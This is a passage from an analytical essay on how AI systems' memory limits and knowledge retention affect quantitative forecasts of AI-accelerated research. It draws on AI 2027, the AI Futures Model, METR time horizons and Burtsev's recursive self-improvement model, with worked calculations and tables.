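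Poor memory can also slow the work that AI does. GPT-6 Astra took about 3.7 times as long to solve the same ARC-AGI-3 games with the weaker memory. If research slowed equally, the speed-up on the work AI does (s) would fall from 10 to 2.7, and the overall speed-up with AI doing 80% of the work would fall from 3.6 to 2.0.

The formula assumes that research steps happen one after another and that AI cannot shorten the time spent waiting. If training runs take up 30 of the 100 days and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project still takes 37 days. The agent in the running example spends most of its month waiting, so better memory would help mainly by letting it avoid unnecessary runs.

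Training could also raise f, even if the models still could not remember last month's experiments. Forethought points out that AI companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, so they may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

### Time horizons and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, explicitly includes memory in its forecast. Its summary presents the scenario as a best guess, informed by trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. In the scenario, the leading company gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, when AI systems are already doing much of the research.

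*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reproduces the explanation. It compares existing models to a person with short-term memory loss, who must keep writing down thoughts to know what is going on a few minutes later. With neuralese, a model would no longer need those notes and could reason for longer. In the scenario, faster research therefore helps produce better memory, which speeds up research further.

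As of October 2026, that date is still five months away. Preserved reasoning and compaction have already provided part of the benefit more simply, greatly raising Astra's game scores with the same weights. A harness with these features still falls well short of the memory the scenario describes.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since published *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. Its date for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than in the group's earlier model, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. The December update does not single out memory as a cause of the delay. Poor memory could explain a small early speed-up, but so could weak judgement or a shortage of computing power.

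The newer model relies partly on METR's time horizon, so it accounts for memory only as far as the horizon tasks require it. If an experienced employee works five times as fast as the newcomers whose times set the task lengths, AI's horizon must double another 2.3 times to match a given length of the employee's work. At four months per doubling, that adds about nine months to the forecast.

A larger uncertainty is whether later doublings will be easier or harder than earlier ones. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take only 40 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that the parameter for this in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Memory may affect this parameter too, because a memory limit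 that matters only on long projects would make later doublings harder, and solving it would make them easier. But nobody has estimated how much of the 21-year difference is due to memory. METR's model has eight parameters instead of 33, partly to make such assumptions easier to understand.

### How much know-how survives each round

The second way memory can change a forecast concerns what a system carries from one round to the next. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of know-how, K. In each round, such as one generation of models, it keeps a share r, and each unit it had produces a new units. Then

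Kₙ₊₁ = (r + a)Kₙ.

With a = 0.05, know-how shrinks by 5% a round if the laboratory keeps 90% of it and grows by 3% a round if it keeps 98%. The break-even point is 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a fairly small difference in memory could determine whether know-how grows or shrinks.

That version assumes that twice the know-how yields twice as many discoveries. Returns usually diminish as the easy ideas run out. One way to represent this is to make new know-how grow with the square root of the stock:

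Kₙ₊₁ = rKₙ + a√Kₙ.

| Share kept each round | After 20 rounds, constant returns | After 20 rounds, diminishing returns | Eventual level, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.2 | No limit, but growth keeps slowing |

With diminishing returns, any steady rate of forgetting eventually stops growth, because losses rise in proportion to the stock while discoveries rise more slowly. Growth stops when the stock reaches (a/(1 − r))², so raising retention (r) from 98% to 99% quadruples the final level from 6.25 to 25. After 20 rounds, however, the laboratory that keeps 98% is not very far behind one that keeps everything. A short experiment could therefore miss most of the long-run effect of forgetting.

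The feedback loop could instead produce increasing returns, as it does in Cunningham and colleagues' model when E is above 1. Suppose new know-how grows with K to the power 1.5. A laboratory that keeps 98% of its know-how then starts growing immediately, and its growth accelerates. One that keeps only 90% shrinks unless it begins with more than four units. Steady forgetting does not change the condition E > 1, because it removes the same percentage from a small stock as from a large one. But it can leave a system with too little know-how for acceleration to begin.

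The model treats all know-how as equally useful and equally easy to lose. In practice, a laboratory's best training recipe is in its code and several people know it, while the log of one failed experiment may be in a single file. So a laboratory might keep 99% of what matters and 50% of everything else. It could also use more computing to rediscover what it lost.

### How well improvements reach successors

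Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a closely related question about new improvements. An advance in AI's research ability matters for the next round only if it gets through evaluation, integration, training and deployment and ends up in a working successor. Burtsev compares this feedback with the rising difficulty of research:

R = (χ × gain) / σ.

The gain is how much a small advance in research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the share of that gain that reaches successor systems, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Suppose an advance could raise productivity by 3%, half of that gain reaches successors, and research becomes 2% harder in the meantime. Then R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect of the advance shrinks over successive rounds. If the full 3% reached successors, R would be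 1.5 and the effect would grow.

Chen and colleagues describe a "scientific amnesia" in which a company keeps a trained model but not the lessons of training it. This would lower χ. Many things that have little to do with memory would also lower it, so a laboratory with excellent memory could still have a low χ. Burtsev mentions work that fails evaluation, work that nobody can run safely, and queues for human review and experiments.

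χ also differs from the share r in the retention model, which describes how much old know-how the laboratory keeps. With both in place, know-how multiplies by r + χa each round. If the laboratory keeps 98%, each unit produces 0.05 new units and only half of those reach the successor, the stock grows by 0.5% a round instead of 3%. A record of every past result would not help much if new results never entered the next model.

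Improvements can also reach successors at other organisations. Burtsev shows that several laboratories could together sustain accelerating progress even if none could do so alone, provided enough of each one's improvements spread to the others. Published papers and shared code would act as a common external memory. Secrecy would weaken that memory, even if each laboratory kept a perfect record of its own work.

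### Which of these quantities has anyone measured?

Some inputs to the forecasts have rough estimates, but the ones closest to memory have none.

| Quantity | Closest available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research AI can do, f | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research | Includes supervised work and is not a share of people's time |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9%, from Cunningham and colleagues | Relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity |
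| Share of know-how kept each round, r | None | Tests of compaction cover single tasks, not generations of models |
| Share of gains reaching successors, χ | None | Burtsev assumes that it starts at half |

The share of work that AI does, f, is hard to infer even when the overall speed-up is known. Amodei estimated that AI sped up Anthropic's progress by up to 20%. A 20% speed-up would correspond to f = 0.19 if AI did its share of the work ten times as fast, but f = 0.33 if it worked only twice as fast.

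Burtsev says existing evidence doesn't separately identify the gain, χ or σ. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, and they ask companies to publish it. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure the effect of extra AI capability on researchers' productivity. Such a trial would measure the effect of memory only if it also varied what the AI could remember.

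A METR experiment, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how returns change over time. It compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found early improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run. They may have slowed because they had used up the easy ideas, because they failed to build on what they had already tried, or for some other reason.

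### How far would unlimited memory move a forecast?

None of these forecasts includes a version with unlimited memory. Burtsev's equation allows a rough calculation of that case if we treat χ as depending entirely on memory. This overstates the role of memory, because χ also covers review, testing and deployment.

In Burtsev's scenarios, AGI is halfway to the limit of what the current approach can achieve, and superintelligence is 80% of the way there. Without feedback from AI to research, the model reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96, a pace Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. In a scenario with moderate feedback, the gain is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves, and improvements take six months to affect research. The top and bottom rows of the table are approximate solutions of the same equation with χ held constant.

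| Share of gains that reaches successors | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at half | 15.9 | 41.7 |
| Rises from half towards all (Burtsev's scenario) | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| All, from the start | 11.2 | 20.9 |

In this scenario, perfect transmission would bring AGI forward by less than two years and superintelligence by about four. If transmission failed to improve, superintelligence would arrive 17 years later. Perfect transmission has the smaller effect because Burtsev already assumes that transmission will get much better as AI advances. Other forecasts, such as those that start from full automation, may rest on similar unstated assumptions.

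The effect is smaller when AI contributes less to research, because there are fewer improvements for better memory to pass on. With a gain of 0.5 instead of 3, perfect transmission would bring AGI forward by only about seven months, from 21.4 years to 20.8.

Memory could also shorten the delay before an improvement affects research, for example if agents read about it in notes instead of waiting for the next model. Removing the six-month delay would save about seven months of the 12.9 years to AGI in the moderate scenario. It would save about a year and a half of the 4.5 years in Burtsev's fastest scenario, because waiting for successors takes up a much larger share of the total time.

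These calculations keep the limit of the current approach fixed. Burtsev notes that a new architecture or training method could raise that limit and start another period of rapid improvement. Longer context or better notes probably wouldn't raise it, but a method that let models learn as efficiently as people do might, and its effect could then be much larger than the differences in the table.
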